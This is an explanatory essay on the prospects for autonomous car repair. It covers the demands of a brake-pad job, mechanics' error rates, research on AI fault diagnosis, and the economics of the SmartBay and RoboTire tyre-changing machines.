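# When could AI repair cars? Autonomous mechanical repair and the general-purpose robots it would need

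## What repairing a car requires

Car repair means finding out why a vehicle does not run as it should and fixing it. Mechanics also do routine service on parts such as tyres, oil and filters, which is planned and nearly the same on every car. In autonomous car repair, machines would do all of this, from taking the customer's complaint to the test drive. Special-purpose machines already do a few of the routine jobs, but no robot yet does all of a mechanic's work.

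People outside robotics often ask when robots will repair cars, because software has begun to do office work and the garage is a familiar place to see skilled manual work. In a Car Talk forum thread, *Will AI robots eventually fix cars?*, one contributor could imagine AI replacing accountants and lawyers but not mechanics. Another pointed out that robots already help surgeons operate on bodies, whose organs are not always in the expected place, whereas car parts have standard positions. Others answered that the surgeon controls the surgical robot throughout, and that a machine that pays for itself in a $100,000 operation may never do so on a $1,000 head gasket. The trade press is also doubtful. Vehicle Service Pros' *AI and the future of auto repair* (2025) told technicians that it would be years, if ever, before AI robots replaced them.

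The physical side of car repair is what roboticists call manipulation, which means changing the position or state of objects by touching them. Dexterity is skill in manipulation that needs fine control of position, force and grip. *Automotive Service Technicians and Mechanics*, a profile in the US Department of Labor's occupational database O*NET OnLine, lists both manual dexterity (grasping and assembling things quickly with the hands and arms) and finger dexterity (precise finger movements on very small objects) among a mechanic's abilities.

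A general-purpose robot is one that people can give many different physical tasks without rebuilding it for each. It need not be a humanoid, a robot with a roughly human body plan of two arms, a torso, and legs or a wheeled base. Transfer means success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training data. Car repair requires a lot of transfer, because nobody can train a robot on every rusted bolt in advance.

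### Front brake pads on a ten-year-old car

A disc brake slows a wheel by squeezing a metal disc between two friction pads. A clamp called the caliper straddles the disc. When the driver presses the pedal, fluid pushes a piston out of the caliper against the inner pad, and the caliper slides along guide pins so that the outer pad presses too. The pads wear down with use. A Honda procedure, *Front Brake Pads Inspection and Replacement*, lists new pads as 8.5 to 9.5 mm thick and sets the replacement limit at 1.6 mm. Replacing them is an ordinary job. Tesla's *Brake Pad Kit* procedure for cars with sport brakes allots 0.72 hours, about 43 minutes.

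The steps below follow the order in *Front brake pad replacement* (2023) by Valeo, a parts maker, and *Change Car Front Brake Pads* by Haynes, a publisher of repair manuals. Some of the inspection steps come from the *Vauxhall Workshop Repair Guides*. The labels on the right are a judgement about what makes each step hard for a machine, and many steps could have two. Perception means seeing or hearing what state a part is in, and reasoning means deciding what to do about it. Force means pushing, turning and feeling for resistance. Precision means placing a part within a small tolerance, and access means reaching a spot that other parts obstruct.

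| Step | What the mechanic does | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the procedure, torque values and parts for this model | Reasoning |
| 2 | Loosens the wheel nuts | Force |
| 3 | Raises the front, sets it on stands, checks that it is steady | Perception |
| 4 | Takes off the nuts and lifts the wheel away | Force |
| 5 | Measures the inner and outer pads | Access |
| 6 | Inspects the disc for cracks and damage | Perception |
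| 7 | Decides whether the disc needs replacing too | Reasoning |
| 8 | Frees the brake hose bracket from the suspension strut | Access |
| 9 | Loosens the caliper bolt | Force |
| 10 | Swings the caliper clear without straining the hose | Access |
| 11 | Pulls out the old pads | Force |
| 12 | Unhooks the springs and clips, noting how they sat | Precision |
| 13 | Brushes rust and dirt out of the bracket | Access |
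| 14 | Looks for split or torn rubber boots | Perception |
| 15 | Slides the guide pins in and out, feeling for binding | Force |
| 16 | Decides whether pins, boots or caliper need replacing | Reasoning |
| 17 | Pushes the piston back into its bore | Force |
| 18 | Checks that the new pads and clips match the old | Perception |
| 19 | Spreads a thin film of grease on the contact points only | Precision |
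| 20 | Presses the new clips into the bracket | Precision |
| 21 | Slides the new pads into their seats, the right way round | Precision |
| 22 | Hooks the springs back on | Precision |
| 23 | Lowers the caliper over the pads | Precision |
| 24 | Starts the caliper bolt by hand so that the threads engage | Precision |
| 25 | Tightens it to the specified torque | Force |
| 26 | Refits the hose bracket | Access |
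| 27 | Hangs the wheel and runs the nuts on | Force |
| 28 | Presses the pedal until it is firm, then turns the wheel by hand to feel for drag | Force |
| 29 | Lowers the car and tightens the nuts evenly to torque | Force |
| 30 | Drives slowly, listening and feeling, then beds the pads in | Perception |

Reasoning is the main demand in three of the thirty steps, and force is the main demand in ten. Haynes' *Front Brake Pad Replacement* advises changing the pads on both front wheels at the same time to keep the braking force even. This means repeating steps 4 to 27 on the other side, for a total of 54 steps.

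Some of the most routine steps in changing brake pads matter most. Pushing the piston back leaves a gap, and the car has no brakes until the first presses of the pedal close it. Family Handyman's *How to Change Brake Pads* warns readers not to start the engine or put the car in gear until they have pumped the pedal firm. It also advises against using an impact wrench on the wheel nuts, because uneven tightening tilts the disc slightly on its hub and later makes the pedal pulse. Misplaced grease is also a risk, since contaminated discs and pads reduce stopping ability, according to the Honda manual page in ManualsLib's *Conventional Brake Components*.

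On a new car, a mechanic could follow the table almost step by step. After ten years of water and road salt, the caliper bolt may have rusted into its thread. The mechanic leans on a longer bar and feels whether the bolt is starting to turn or starting to twist. If it is twisting, the mechanic stops and tries penetrating oil or heat. If the mechanic misjudges this, the bolt snaps and has to be drilled out, and a job of under an hour takes an afternoon. Someone may also have rounded off the bolt's head with the wrong socket, so that every ordinary tool slips and the mechanic has to find something else that will grip in the space available.

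A missing clip is a different problem because the mechanic has to notice that it is absent. In a second brake pad procedure, Tesla tells technicians to always check the anti-rattle clip for damage. Comparing the two front wheels helps, unless both clips are missing.

Earlier repairs that nobody recorded add uncertainty. Even an unmodified car can leave some doubt. *Disc Pad (Front) Replacement*, a Mazda procedure, begins by having the mechanic identify from the caliper's shape which of two types the car has. If a previous owner fitted a caliper from another version of the model, or a bolt of the wrong length, the procedure is wrong for that car, and the mechanic can discover this only by examining the parts.

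The job can also change halfway through because of what the mechanic finds. The *Vauxhall Workshop Repair Guides* list four conditions to look for at the guide pins: restricted movement, looseness in the mounting bracket, seized or binding pins, and split or torn boots. Any of these means replacing the pins, the boots or both, so the mechanic has to call the customer and perhaps wait for parts while the car sits on its stands. Engineers call a collection of such cases, each rare but together common, the long tail.

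### The rest of the job

O*NET OnLine's task list for auto mechanics has thirty lines, one of which covers brakes. Roughly eight of the thirty are diagnosis and inspection, including test drives, troubleshooting ignition and emissions systems, and measuring parts for wear. Five are routine service, counting wheel alignment and engine tuning along with oil, filters and spark plugs. Twelve are repair, from rewiring instrument panels to rebuilding transmissions. The last five are planning, estimating costs, conferring with customers, conferring with supervisors, and keeping the work area clean. Several lines fit two groups. For example, one covers both diagnosing and replacing engine management systems.

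Routine service probably takes up a much larger share of a dealer's working day than its five lines in thirty suggest. JD Power's *Auto Dealer Service Satisfaction Improves amid Challenges from Aftermarket* (2026), a survey of people with cars one to three years old, found that most visits to dealers' service departments are for maintenance, such as oil changes and tyre rotations. Vehicle Service Pros expects maintenance and repair to keep filling more bays than specialised diagnosis. A machine limited to routine service could therefore still be worth buying.

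O*NET OnLine also reports how mechanics describe their working conditions. Of those who responded, 96% use their hands continually or almost continually, 91% are exposed to contaminants every day, and 48% work in cramped spaces or awkward positions every day. Exactness is extremely important for 56%, and 40% say an error would have extremely serious consequences. A robot for this work has to be strong, careful, dirt-proof and slim enough to fit into cramped spaces.

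According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automotive Service Technicians and Mechanics*, the United States had about 805,600 mechanics' jobs in 2024, with a median annual wage of $49,670. Dealers employed 32% of these workers, independent mechanical and electrical repair shops employed 26%, and 14% were self-employed. The Bureau projects that the number of jobs will grow 4% by 2034, with about 70,000 openings a year, many of them to replace people who retire or change occupations. It expects older cars and the calibration of safety systems to increase demand for mechanics, and electric vehicles to reduce it somewhat because they need less maintenance.

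Employers describe a more severe shortage. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, wrote in June 2025 that the country needs 400,000 more automotive technicians, a figure that Vehicle Service Pros repeats. That would be half the existing workforce, and it is more plausible as about six years of the Bureau's projected openings than as the number of jobs vacant now. Either way, garages have a reason to buy repair machines that work.

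### Why robots build cars and do not repair them

Robots have worked on car assembly lines for decades, using many of the same tools as mechanics. They can do this because engineers have removed nearly everything that varies. Each car body arrives in the same place, with the same clean holes and new bolts, and the robot at that station repeats one short operation. Vehicle Service Pros notes that work on a customer's car is not repetitive like bolting a chassis together, and that the same system can differ greatly between makes and models. Age adds further variation, as a reader pointed out when The Truth About Cars (2017) asked why robots that can build cars do not service them. New cars, the reader replied, don't have rust.

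Robots are also harder to justify financially in a garage than on an assembly line. Suppose engineers spend $100,000 programming and testing one robot operation. Spread over the first year's work, that comes to 50 cents a car on a line that repeats the operation 200,000 times a year, but $10,000 a car in a garage that does the same job on the same model ten times a year. These numbers are invented, but real ones would have to be very different to reverse the result. A robot that could work out unfamiliar operations for itself would not need to be programmed for each one, which is much of the appeal of general-purpose robots.

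Claude Dinsmoor, a manager at the robot maker Fanuc, told The Truth About Cars that a service bay is much like the general assembly area of a car plant, only less clean. He thought a robot placed in front of a wheel could find the tyre and the nuts easily enough, and he expected task-specific robots to work beside technicians. In the same article, Mehdi Miremadi, who co-wrote a McKinsey Global Institute study, estimated that machines could eventually do 30 to 50 percent of the servicing work that dealers' staff did then, though at the time they cost too much to compete with labour.

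Both men were talking largely about separate machines for separate tasks. Electronics360's *Robots are primed to replace auto mechanics (or are they?)* (2022) pointed out five years later that a garage would then have to buy several machines to do the work of one mechanic. Dinsmoor's argument is good for wheels and fluids, where the robot always deals with roughly the same thing, but it is much weaker for steps 9 to 16 of the brake job.

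### How often mechanics get it wrong

A robot repairs cars reliably if its rate of faulty work is no higher than a human mechanic's, which is well above zero.

JD Power's *Satisfaction with Dealer Service Remains High* (2025), based on responses from 55,210 owners of cars one to three years old, found that US dealers failed to complete 12% of repairs correctly on the first visit. The most common reasons customers gave were that the work did not correct the problem (30%) and that parts were not available (28%). If those percentages are shares of the failed repairs, work that did not correct the problem accounts for about 3.6% of all repairs, and missing parts, which would also delay a robot, for about 3.4%.

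Few of the explanations involve poor manual work. CBT News' *Fix it right the first time*, a column on the same J.D. Power data, blames service advisers who record the complaint badly, faults that technicians cannot reproduce, and known fixes that never reach the technician who needs them. But the data cover nearly new cars, on which few bolts have had time to seize.

JD Power's *Affordability Plays Larger Role in Aftermarket Auto Service* (2026) reports that, by their customers' account, independent shops and chains fixed things correctly the first time more than 95% of the time on average over five years, and did better than dealers every year. Their figures include quick oil changes and tyre replacement, which are hard to get wrong, so the comparison favours them somewhat.

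Customers can report only what they notice, so a better test is to plant faults in a car and count how many the garage finds. The German automobile club ADAC has run such tests for years. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, analysed ADAC's tests of 134 garages in 2006 and from 2008 to 2010. Each garage received a car due for inspection with five faults, typically a dead number-plate lamp, low pressure in the spare wheel, a loose exhaust, low coolant and a misaimed headlight. All five were on the carmakers' inspection lists. The garages found 4.24 of the five on average, missing about 15%, and at least one garage found none. The data are old and cover only inspection.

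So mechanics fail to fix the problem in somewhere between one visit in twenty and one in eight, depending on the mix of work, and they overlook about one easy fault in seven. These figures don't distinguish a rattle from a brake failure, and a robot that matched the average but made more dangerous mistakes would not be as good as a mechanic.

### Three milestones

"AI can repair cars" could describe a machine that changes oil or one that rebuilds a gearbox, and a forecast for one is little help in forecasting the other. We therefore use three separate milestones. Their numerical thresholds are our own choices, not industry standards, though the limits on return visits come from the JD Power figures. An outsider with access to a garage's records could check whether each milestone has been met.

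- Automated service bay: a purpose-built station does a few routine jobs on many car models, with a person on call. It passes when a station open to paying customers has done at least three different routine jobs, across at least 50 models, on 1,000 cars in a row. A person may step in on no more than one car in ten, and no more than 5% of the cars may come back for the same work.
- Supervised general repair: a general-purpose robot does most common jobs in an ordinary garage, with human help when it is stuck. It passes when one robot, in a garage that nobody has rebuilt around it, takes on the twenty commonest jobs there for three months, including brake pads on ten-year-old cars. It must finish at least eight jobs in ten without anyone else touching the car, and no more than 12% of its repairs may need doing again.
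- Unaided general repair: robots do the whole range of a mechanic's work, at a mechanic's reliability, without human help. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, counts as help. The robots pass when, at several garages, they have taken every car that came in for a year, seized bolts and undocumented repairs included. Their return visits, their score on planted faults and their count of dangerous errors must all be no worse than those of human garages with the same mix of cars.

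## Finding the fault

Diagnosis means finding the cause of a car's problem so that the mechanic repairs the right part. It starts with the driver's complaint, which may be no more than "it feels sluggish". The car's computers store fault codes when a sensor reading falls outside its expected range, and report live readings such as engine speed and coolant temperature. A mechanic gets both by plugging a scan tool into a socket near the steering wheel. Some evidence, such as a hiss from the engine, a smell of burning rubber or a wet patch under the radiator, never reaches the computers.

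The mechanic uses this evidence to list possible causes and judge which are most likely, then runs a test whose result would differ depending on the real cause. Each result shortens or reorders the list. The mechanic keeps testing until one cause remains, or until replacing a part costs less than testing it.

AI systems can follow the same procedure. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, built one around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and collected 303 mechanical, electrical and hydraulic problems from technical forums to test it on. The model lists possible causes and gives each a weight for how plausible it is. When the user answers a question, the model estimates how well the answer fits each cause, and the software updates the weights:

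$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\,\phi_i}{\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of cause $i$ before the answer, and $\phi_i$ is larger when the answer fits that cause better. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one. The software limits how much a single answer can change the weights, and Marozzo and Liò treat them as rough guides rather than true probabilities.

One of their examples is a water pump that sometimes fails to start. A blockage could be the cause, but is less likely if the pump delivers water normally once running. The system looks for evidence against its leading cause, because language models tend to settle too early on a plausible answer or on whatever the user already believes. The list of causes also has an "other cause" entry, and the system can add a new cause when an answer supports one.

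A system can choose the next test by comparing how much each one is likely to reveal. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) describes a method for doctors that would suit mechanics too. A language model generates likely results for each available test, and the method uses these to compute the test's expected information gain, which is how far its result would shift the current diagnosis on average. The method recommends another test only if the result would probably change the diagnosis significantly.

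### One fault code, three causes

A fault code identifies a symptom but not the faulty part. Bökelmann, Glitza and colleagues (2026), in *autowerkstatt4null*, give the example of a code for an implausible signal from the sensor that measures air pressure in the engine's intake. The fault could be in the sensor, its power supply, its wiring or the computer that reads it. Mechanics rule these out one at a time, which can take hours or days. The tools that carmakers use to check engine software also flag a deviation without identifying the type of fault or its source (Abboush, 2026, *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*).

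The code P0171, "system too lean", is a common example. A lean engine is getting too much air for its fuel. The engine's computer measures the incoming air with an airflow sensor, injects fuel to match, and checks the exhaust with an oxygen sensor. If the exhaust contains too much oxygen, the computer adds fuel. This correction is called the fuel trim, and a trim of +15% means the computer is injecting 15% more fuel than it calculated. If the trim stays too high for too long, the computer stores P0171.

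At least three faults can produce this code. Air may leak in through a cracked hose after the airflow sensor, so the computer doesn't count it (a vacuum leak). A dirty airflow sensor may report less air than is entering. Or a weak fuel pump may deliver less fuel than the computer calculated. The oxygen sensor's reading is much the same in all three cases.

| Cause | Fuel trim at idle | Fuel trim at cruising speed | Fuel pressure |
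|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum leak | High | Close to zero | Normal |
| Dirty airflow sensor | High | High | Normal |
| Weak fuel pump | High | High | Low |

Diagnostic Signal's *P0171 System Too Lean*, a guide for car owners, describes the difference in fuel trim. At idle the engine takes in little air and the suction in the intake is strongest, so air from a leak makes up a large share of the total. At cruising speed the same leak has little effect.

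Suppose a mechanic initially thinks a leak is 50% likely, the airflow sensor 30% and the pump 20%. (These numbers are invented.) Comparing the trims separates the leak from the other two causes. This gives one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fuel pressure test separates only the pump from the rest, and gives about 0.72 bits on average. The mechanic should therefore compare the trims first, which is also less work. If the trim stays high at cruising speed, the leak is ruled out, the sensor becomes 60% likely and the pump 40%, and the pressure test would now give 0.97 bits on average.

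This assumes that the tests never mislead and that the list is complete. *Code P0171*, another owners' guide, lists eight common causes. One is a faulty oxygen sensor, in which case the mixture may not be lean at all.

People who assume a fault code identifies the part to replace can waste money. Motor1's *Man Gets AutoZone Car Code* describes a customer who relied on ChatGPT and a code reading from AutoZone, a parts retailer, and had a mechanic fit a part without diagnosing the car first. When the customer disputed the result and asked whether the garage was scamming him, the mechanic replied that he had offered a diagnosis beforehand and that the customer still had to pay.

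### How well AI models diagnose

The most relevant measurements on real vehicles come from trucks. Zafar, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2026), in *When More Modalities Hurt*, trained small neural networks on 885 engine problems from one manufacturer's service records. The networks assigned each problem to one of five component groups: mechanical parts, fuel, cooling, intake and exhaust, and electronics. Always choosing the most common group would be right 41.5% of the time.

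| Information given to the network | Correct group |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings only | 47.0% |
| Fault codes only | 58.0% |
| Written complaint only | 65.3% |
| Complaint and fault codes, best training method | 68.8% |

In the best method, Zafar and colleagues randomly switched off one kind of input during training so that the network could not rely on the complaint alone. Its 3.5-point gain over using only the complaint was not statistically significant. It raised accuracy on fuel-system faults from 15% to 38%, which is still poor. The network that used only sensor readings was probably choosing intake and exhaust for almost everything. It identified 93% of the faults in that group, which was the most common, but its overall accuracy implies that it got only about 75 of the other 518 cases right.

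Even 68.8% overstates how close this is to a mechanic's diagnosis, because a correct answer identifies only the group, not the part. Technicians also wrote up the complaints, so the most useful input already included a trained person's observations.

Language models find faults better when they can get more evidence, at least in simulation. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) simulated an espresso machine with nine possible faults. A model received readings from eight sensors and named a fault. If it was wrong, it could take one of four actions, such as refilling the tank, and read one more sensor before trying again, up to ten times. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right the first time in 61.1% of cases. The best commercial models needed fewer than two attempts on average, while random guessing without repeating wrong answers needed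 five. Commercial models almost never ran out of attempts.

Newer models may do better on such tests, but not always. Claude 5 Sonnet averaged 2.26 attempts, while the older Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 1.74.

Finding faults was also much easier in the simulation than in a garage. The model got immediate, free feedback on each guess, whereas a wrong guess in a garage can mean buying and fitting a part the car did not need. Every reading was also available on request, without anyone having to remove a cover.

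Few studies compare AI with human technicians, and the closest one concerns heating and cooling equipment in buildings. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), people who had worked with the equipment correctly answered 43.8% of questions about air-handling units and 41.7% of those about chillers, and the best person scored 67.5%. Leading language models solved many of the questions that these people could not, though the models seemed to learn the vocabulary of fault detection more reliably than the reasoning. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for cars, in which AI models and mechanics diagnose the same faulty vehicles. The planted faults that ADAC uses to test garages would suit such a study.

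Studies of repair advice give mixed results. *Advancing Vehicle Diagnostic*, a thesis that used owners' complaints to the US road safety agency, found that language models became less accurate as the tasks became more realistic, and that older kinds of classifier generally sorted complaints better. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) tested six models on 991 questions about phones, computers and data recovery. GPT-5.4 did best, but all six made significant errors, and some of the data recovery advice risked destroying the data.

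Mechanics who have tried chatbots informally are often impressed. A workshop manager who rated three chatbots' answers for a vehicle-scrappage firm found them much better than he had expected, according to Auto Express' *Car-tifical intelligence?* Bodyshop Magazine's *Putting ChatGPT car fault diagnosis to the test* describes another small trial, in which a mechanic judged ChatGPT's answers to complaints such as a knocking sound while driving. Each trial relied on one person's opinion. In the second, ChatGPT also got a description of the knocking instead of the sound, and a mechanic learns a lot from hearing it.

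Haakan Light, who trains technicians for the scan-tool maker TOPDON, told Vehicle Service Pros about AI's successes and failures in diagnosing cars. One AI model confused lean readings with rich ones until he corrected it. A customer brought one of Light's colleagues a list of possible causes from ChatGPT that omitted the real one, a vacuum leak. Choosing better tests can't make up for such an omission unless the system allows for causes it has not listed. But when Light gave an AI model several scans of one car, it identified the gateway, a unit that connects the car's computer networks, as the likely source of the fault, and the gateway turned out to be defective.

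### AI tools in garages

Several companies sell AI assistants to garages, and most of what they have published is claims about their own products. Bosch's assistant compares a car's data with manufacturers' instructions and Bosch's own database of past repairs, then gives the mechanic a prioritised list, according to Autosphere's *Bosch Augments ESI[tronic] Diagnostic Platform with Conversational AI Assistant*. THINKCAR, another toolmaker, says its assistant draws on over 100 million diagnostic records. But in the press release *Is AI Car Diagnostics Accurate?*, the company's engineers say the output should be read as possible causes, not verdicts.

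Much of the current benefit of AI is faster searching. *Domain-Specific Query Understanding for Automotive Applications* (2026) describes an assistant that sends each question to one of several sources: manufacturers' bulletins about known problems, government records of recalls and complaints, repair procedures, or a tool that suggests causes from symptoms. This is useful even if the AI cannot diagnose anything, because a mechanic who finds the right bulletin may not need a diagnosis.

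A field trial that Bökelmann and colleagues ran of their own system, with funding from the German government, shows how hard it is to go further. They gave 51 garages a low-cost oscilloscope, which shows how a voltage changes over time, and planned to train AI models on the recordings. A handful of garages used it daily and others only occasionally. After six months there was still too little data for the AI to give useful feedback. Some garages also lacked a stable internet connection on the workshop floor.

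### Tests that need hands

Diagnosis involves physical work as well as reasoning. For the lean-mixture code, Rick's Free Auto Repair Advice begins with fuel trims, which software can read through the car's socket. The next four steps require someone to reach into the engine bay to inspect the intake duct for cracks, blow smoke into the intake to see where it escapes, check a hose and clean the airflow sensor.

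Electrical faults are similar. To find out whether a wire is broken, a mechanic unplugs the connector at each end and touches a probe to the right pin without bending it. Sometimes the mechanic has to remove a wheel or a plastic cover to reach the connector. Bökelmann and colleagues wanted their software to show garage staff where to attach the probes, but the staff still had to attach them.

Mechanics check for some mechanical faults by hand. To check for a worn wheel bearing, a mechanic lifts the car, grips the wheel at the top and bottom, and rocks it. A worn bearing lets the wheel move slightly, but so can a worn suspension joint, and the mechanic tells them apart by feeling and watching where the movement occurs. Most cars have no sensor that detects this movement.

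Diagnosing a car through conversation can still require physical work. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) includes an example in which an AI model uses yes-or-no questions to trace a car's overheating to a radiator leak. One question is whether any fluid is visibly leaking. A second AI model plays the car's owner and answers at once, but a real owner would have to go and look.

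Software alone therefore cannot finish many diagnoses, however well it reasons. A robot with poor hands cannot finish them either, because inspecting a part often means undoing the same bolts as replacing it.

### AI directs, a person does the handwork

Until robots have better hands, garages can use AI to diagnose faults while a person does the physical work. Audi tried a version of this with human experts in place of AI. *A Robot May Soon Fix Your Car* (Korosec, 2016) describes a remote-controlled robot on wheels, with cameras and a screen, that Audi used in its American dealerships. Mechanics used it to talk to experts at Audi's technical centre in Michigan, who could look at the car through the robot's cameras. The robot did not repair anything itself. Jamie Ludolph, a technician in Atlanta, said it saved him time, but the article gives no measurements.

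A language model can now take the remote expert's place. The YouTube channel Royalty Auto Service had ChatGPT guide a mechanic by voice through a real fault, with some problems along the way, according to SlashGear's *Can AI Accurately Diagnose Car Problems?* In a survey of 1,000 vehicle owners by the parts retailer American Trucks, 56% of those who do their own repairs had used AI chatbots for help, according to ConsumerAffairs' *More drivers are using AI for car repairs*.

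A garage could go further by giving a worker a camera and an earpiece. The worker would show the AI the engine bay, and the AI would say which connector to unplug and what reading to expect. This would help most with electrical faults, where finding the broken wire can take a day and fixing it a few minutes. It would help much less with the brake-pad job, which is mostly manual work.

The person would still need some skill. A camera can't convey how loose a wheel feels, and a beginner may not know how much looseness is normal. The person also has to notice when the AI is wrong, as Light did when the AI confused a lean fuel mixture with a rich one. A bad instruction about brakes could be dangerous.

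If this arrangement spreads, AI will probably take over a mechanic's work by first looking up information and ranking causes, then choosing tests. The physical tests and the repairs will probably come last, at roughly the same time, since they need many of the same hand skills. Cheaper diagnosis could also delay the robots. If AI lets less experienced people do work that now needs an expert, garages will find it easier to hire, and a robot will have to compete with cheaper labour.

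Routine service jobs such as changing the oil or a set of tyres require almost no diagnosis, so companies can build machines for them without solving any of these problems first.

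## Machines that already service cars

Several companies have built machines that each do one routine job, and many started with tyres. Victor Darolfi, who founded the tyre-changing company RoboTire, explained why on The Robot Industry Podcast. All cars, including electric ones, wear out their tyres, and a robot can reach them without going under the bonnet. The work is also heavy, as technicians lift tyres all day and Darolfi put the average one at about 50 pounds (23 kg).

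To change a tyre, a technician raises the car, undoes the wheel nuts and carries the wheel to a tyre-changing machine, which pushes the edge of the tyre away from the metal rim so the tyre comes off. The technician fits and inflates the new tyre, then spins the wheel on a balancer, which shows where to attach small weights so the wheel will not shake at speed. The technician then puts the wheel back on the car. In 2017 Hunter Engineering, an equipment maker, was selling an automatic tyre-mounting machine for more than $30,000, according to The Truth About Cars. Such machines still needed an operator, and most were no faster than someone skilled with hand tools.

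### SmartBay: changing the tyre with the wheel on the car

Automated Tire, a startup in Massachusetts, unveiled a machine called SmartBay in May 2026. The clearest description is by Oitzman (2026), in *Automated Tire decloaks with new autonomous tire-changing SmartBay*. The car goes up on a lift, and the machine approaches from underneath and works on both front or both rear tyres at once. It never removes the wheels. The work goes as follows:

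1. The machine frees the old tyre from the rim, and the operator takes it away.
2. The operator positions the new tyre in the machine, which mounts it.
3. The operator connects an air line to inflate the tyre.
4. The machine balances the wheel on the car, and the operator attaches the weights where they are needed.

SmartBay uses cameras and machine learning to assess each vehicle. Andy Chalofsky, the company's chief executive, told Fox News that it adapts to hundreds of data points per vehicle and has to cope with mud, snow, road salt and brake dust. The company does not seem to have published the system's success rate. It says the same system can handle a Tesla and a large pickup truck, and that what one machine learns about an unfamiliar vehicle could train all the others.

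Leaving the wheel on saves the time it takes to undo the nuts. It also means the machine never has to deal with a seized or rounded wheel nut, and nobody has to tighten the nuts correctly afterwards. The machine balances everything that rotates, including the brake disc, whereas an ordinary balancer spins only the wheel and tyre. The disadvantage is that the wheel blocks access to the brakes and suspension joints. SmartBay's cameras can inspect the brakes and report on their condition, but the machine can't change the pads with the wheel in place.

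### SmartBay's speed and cost

Axios' *AI robot can change your tires in half the time* (2026) reports the company's claims that a full tyre service takes 30 minutes instead of 75, that one technician can run three bays, and that the machine costs $4,900 a month to lease. At that speed, a technician running three bays would finish 24 tyres an hour, 7.5 times the 3.2 finished by hand. Each bay would be only 2.5 times as fast, so the rest of the gain depends on one person keeping three bays running.

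Other reports of the same machine are less favourable. Chalofsky told Fox News that the target for the first machines is 45 minutes, and that 30 minutes may be possible later. Oitzman puts the time by hand at one hour, not 75 minutes.

The table shows calculations from the company's figures at both speeds, assuming that every bay is always busy, a technician works 2,080 hours a year, and three bays need three leases. The pay range comes from Carscoops, which puts a full-time tyre technician's earnings at roughly $35,000 to $50,000 a year.

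| | By hand (75 min) | SmartBay at 45 min | SmartBay at 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres per hour, per bay | 3.2 | 5.3 | 8 |
| Tyres per hour, per technician | 3.2 | 16 | 24 |
| Technician's time available per tyre | 18.8 min | 3.8 min | 2.5 min |
| Pay and lease per car, technician on $50,000 | $30 | $27 | $18 |
| Pay and lease per car, technician on $35,000 | $21 | $25 | $17 |

The third row matters most in a real shop. At the full claimed speed, the operator has two and a half minutes per tyre to remove the old one, position the new one, connect the air and attach the weights. That time also has to cover moving cars in and out and dealing with anything that goes wrong. One person might manage this for an hour, but keeping it up all day sounds hard.

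The cost advantage is also small unless the machine can finish a car in 30 minutes. At 45 minutes it saves about $3 a car if technicians earn $50,000, and loses money if they earn $35,000. If the job takes only an hour by hand, as Oitzman reports, the manual cost at the higher wage falls to $24 and the 45-minute machine is more expensive. Including benefits, injury claims and rent would favor the machine, because it needs fewer people and less space for the same number of cars.

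Volume matters more than any of these. Three leases cost $176,400 a year whether or not any cars arrive. If technicians earn $50,000 a year, the three bays break even with manual work at about 29 cars per working day, enough to keep four or five technicians busy without the machines. At $35,000, they would need about 39 cars a day, more than three bays can handle at 45 minutes a car. Automated Tire's comparison of the lease with an experienced technician's pay is misleading because the shop still has to employ an operator. The machine pays off in a busy shop that cannot hire enough people or has run out of bays.

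Nobody seems to have published an independent test of SmartBay, and neither Oitzman nor Fox News names a customer. Chalofsky told Oitzman that the first version was ready to deploy. Some coverage makes stronger claims than the company does. Kundu reports in *This robot changes tires faster than any mechanic* that the machine needs no human intervention, though an operator has to touch every tyre.

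### What happened to RoboTire

RoboTire took the more obvious approach of copying a technician. The car drove onto an automatic lift. According to *Tire-changing startup RoboTire files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy* (Crowe, 2024), the system used cameras on a robot arm to find the wheel, map it in 3D and identify the right socket for the nuts. Two small arms undid the nuts and two large arms lifted the wheels off, as The Robot Report described. The system passed each wheel to a standard Hunter tyre changer and sent the machine the tyre's size and type, according to Fox News' *AI-powered RoboTire can change 4 tires twice as fast as a human*. Darolfi estimated on the podcast that about 85% of the work was automated, and said the company wanted feedback from real shops before automating the rest.

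Modern Tire Dealer's *RoboTire Files For Bankruptcy* (2024) lists customer installations of RoboTire's system at a Discount Tire store in Arizona in summer 2022, at Creamery Tire near Philadelphia later that year, and at a second Discount Tire store in Texas in February 2023. By late 2023, Darolfi had reported a fifth working system. RoboTire filed for liquidation in January 2024.

The time the company claimed for changing four tyres rose as the machine got closer to ordinary use. Darolfi said 10 minutes in *Your next tire change could be performed by a robot* (2020) and 15 on the podcast, for a system working in a shop. The Robot Report gave 25 when the Texas store got its machine. Darolfi estimated that the job took an hour by hand, so at 25 minutes the robot was 2.4 times as fast as one technician. But it took up about two bays, so it was only 1.2 times as fast per bay. The Truth About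 Cars' *Robotic Tire Changing Business Goes Bust* found the footage of the arm impressive but doubted that the robot saved as much time as the company claimed.

Robotire's *Voluntary Petition for Non-Individuals Filing for Bankruptcy* (2024) values two finished systems at $400,000 each and lists an open contract with the US Air Force worth about $348,000. It also values the company's large industrial arms at $60,000 each and its small ones at $20,000. If those were the arms used in the product, a set of four, two of each size, would account for about $160,000 of the $400,000. The lift, tools, tyre equipment and assembly would make up the rest, so cheaper arms alone would not have made the system cheap.

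Darolfi wanted to charge shops for the robot as a service, at roughly what they already paid a person to change tyres. At $50,000 a year, recovering the cost of a $400,000 machine would take eight years, not counting maintenance. He also claimed that the robot did the work of three or four ordinary bays. A shop that paid three or four times as much would cover the cost in two to three years, but it would need enough customers to keep three or four technicians busy, and many garages do not have them. The trade publication Ratchet+Wrench's *Innovate* called price probably the biggest obstacle for shop owners.

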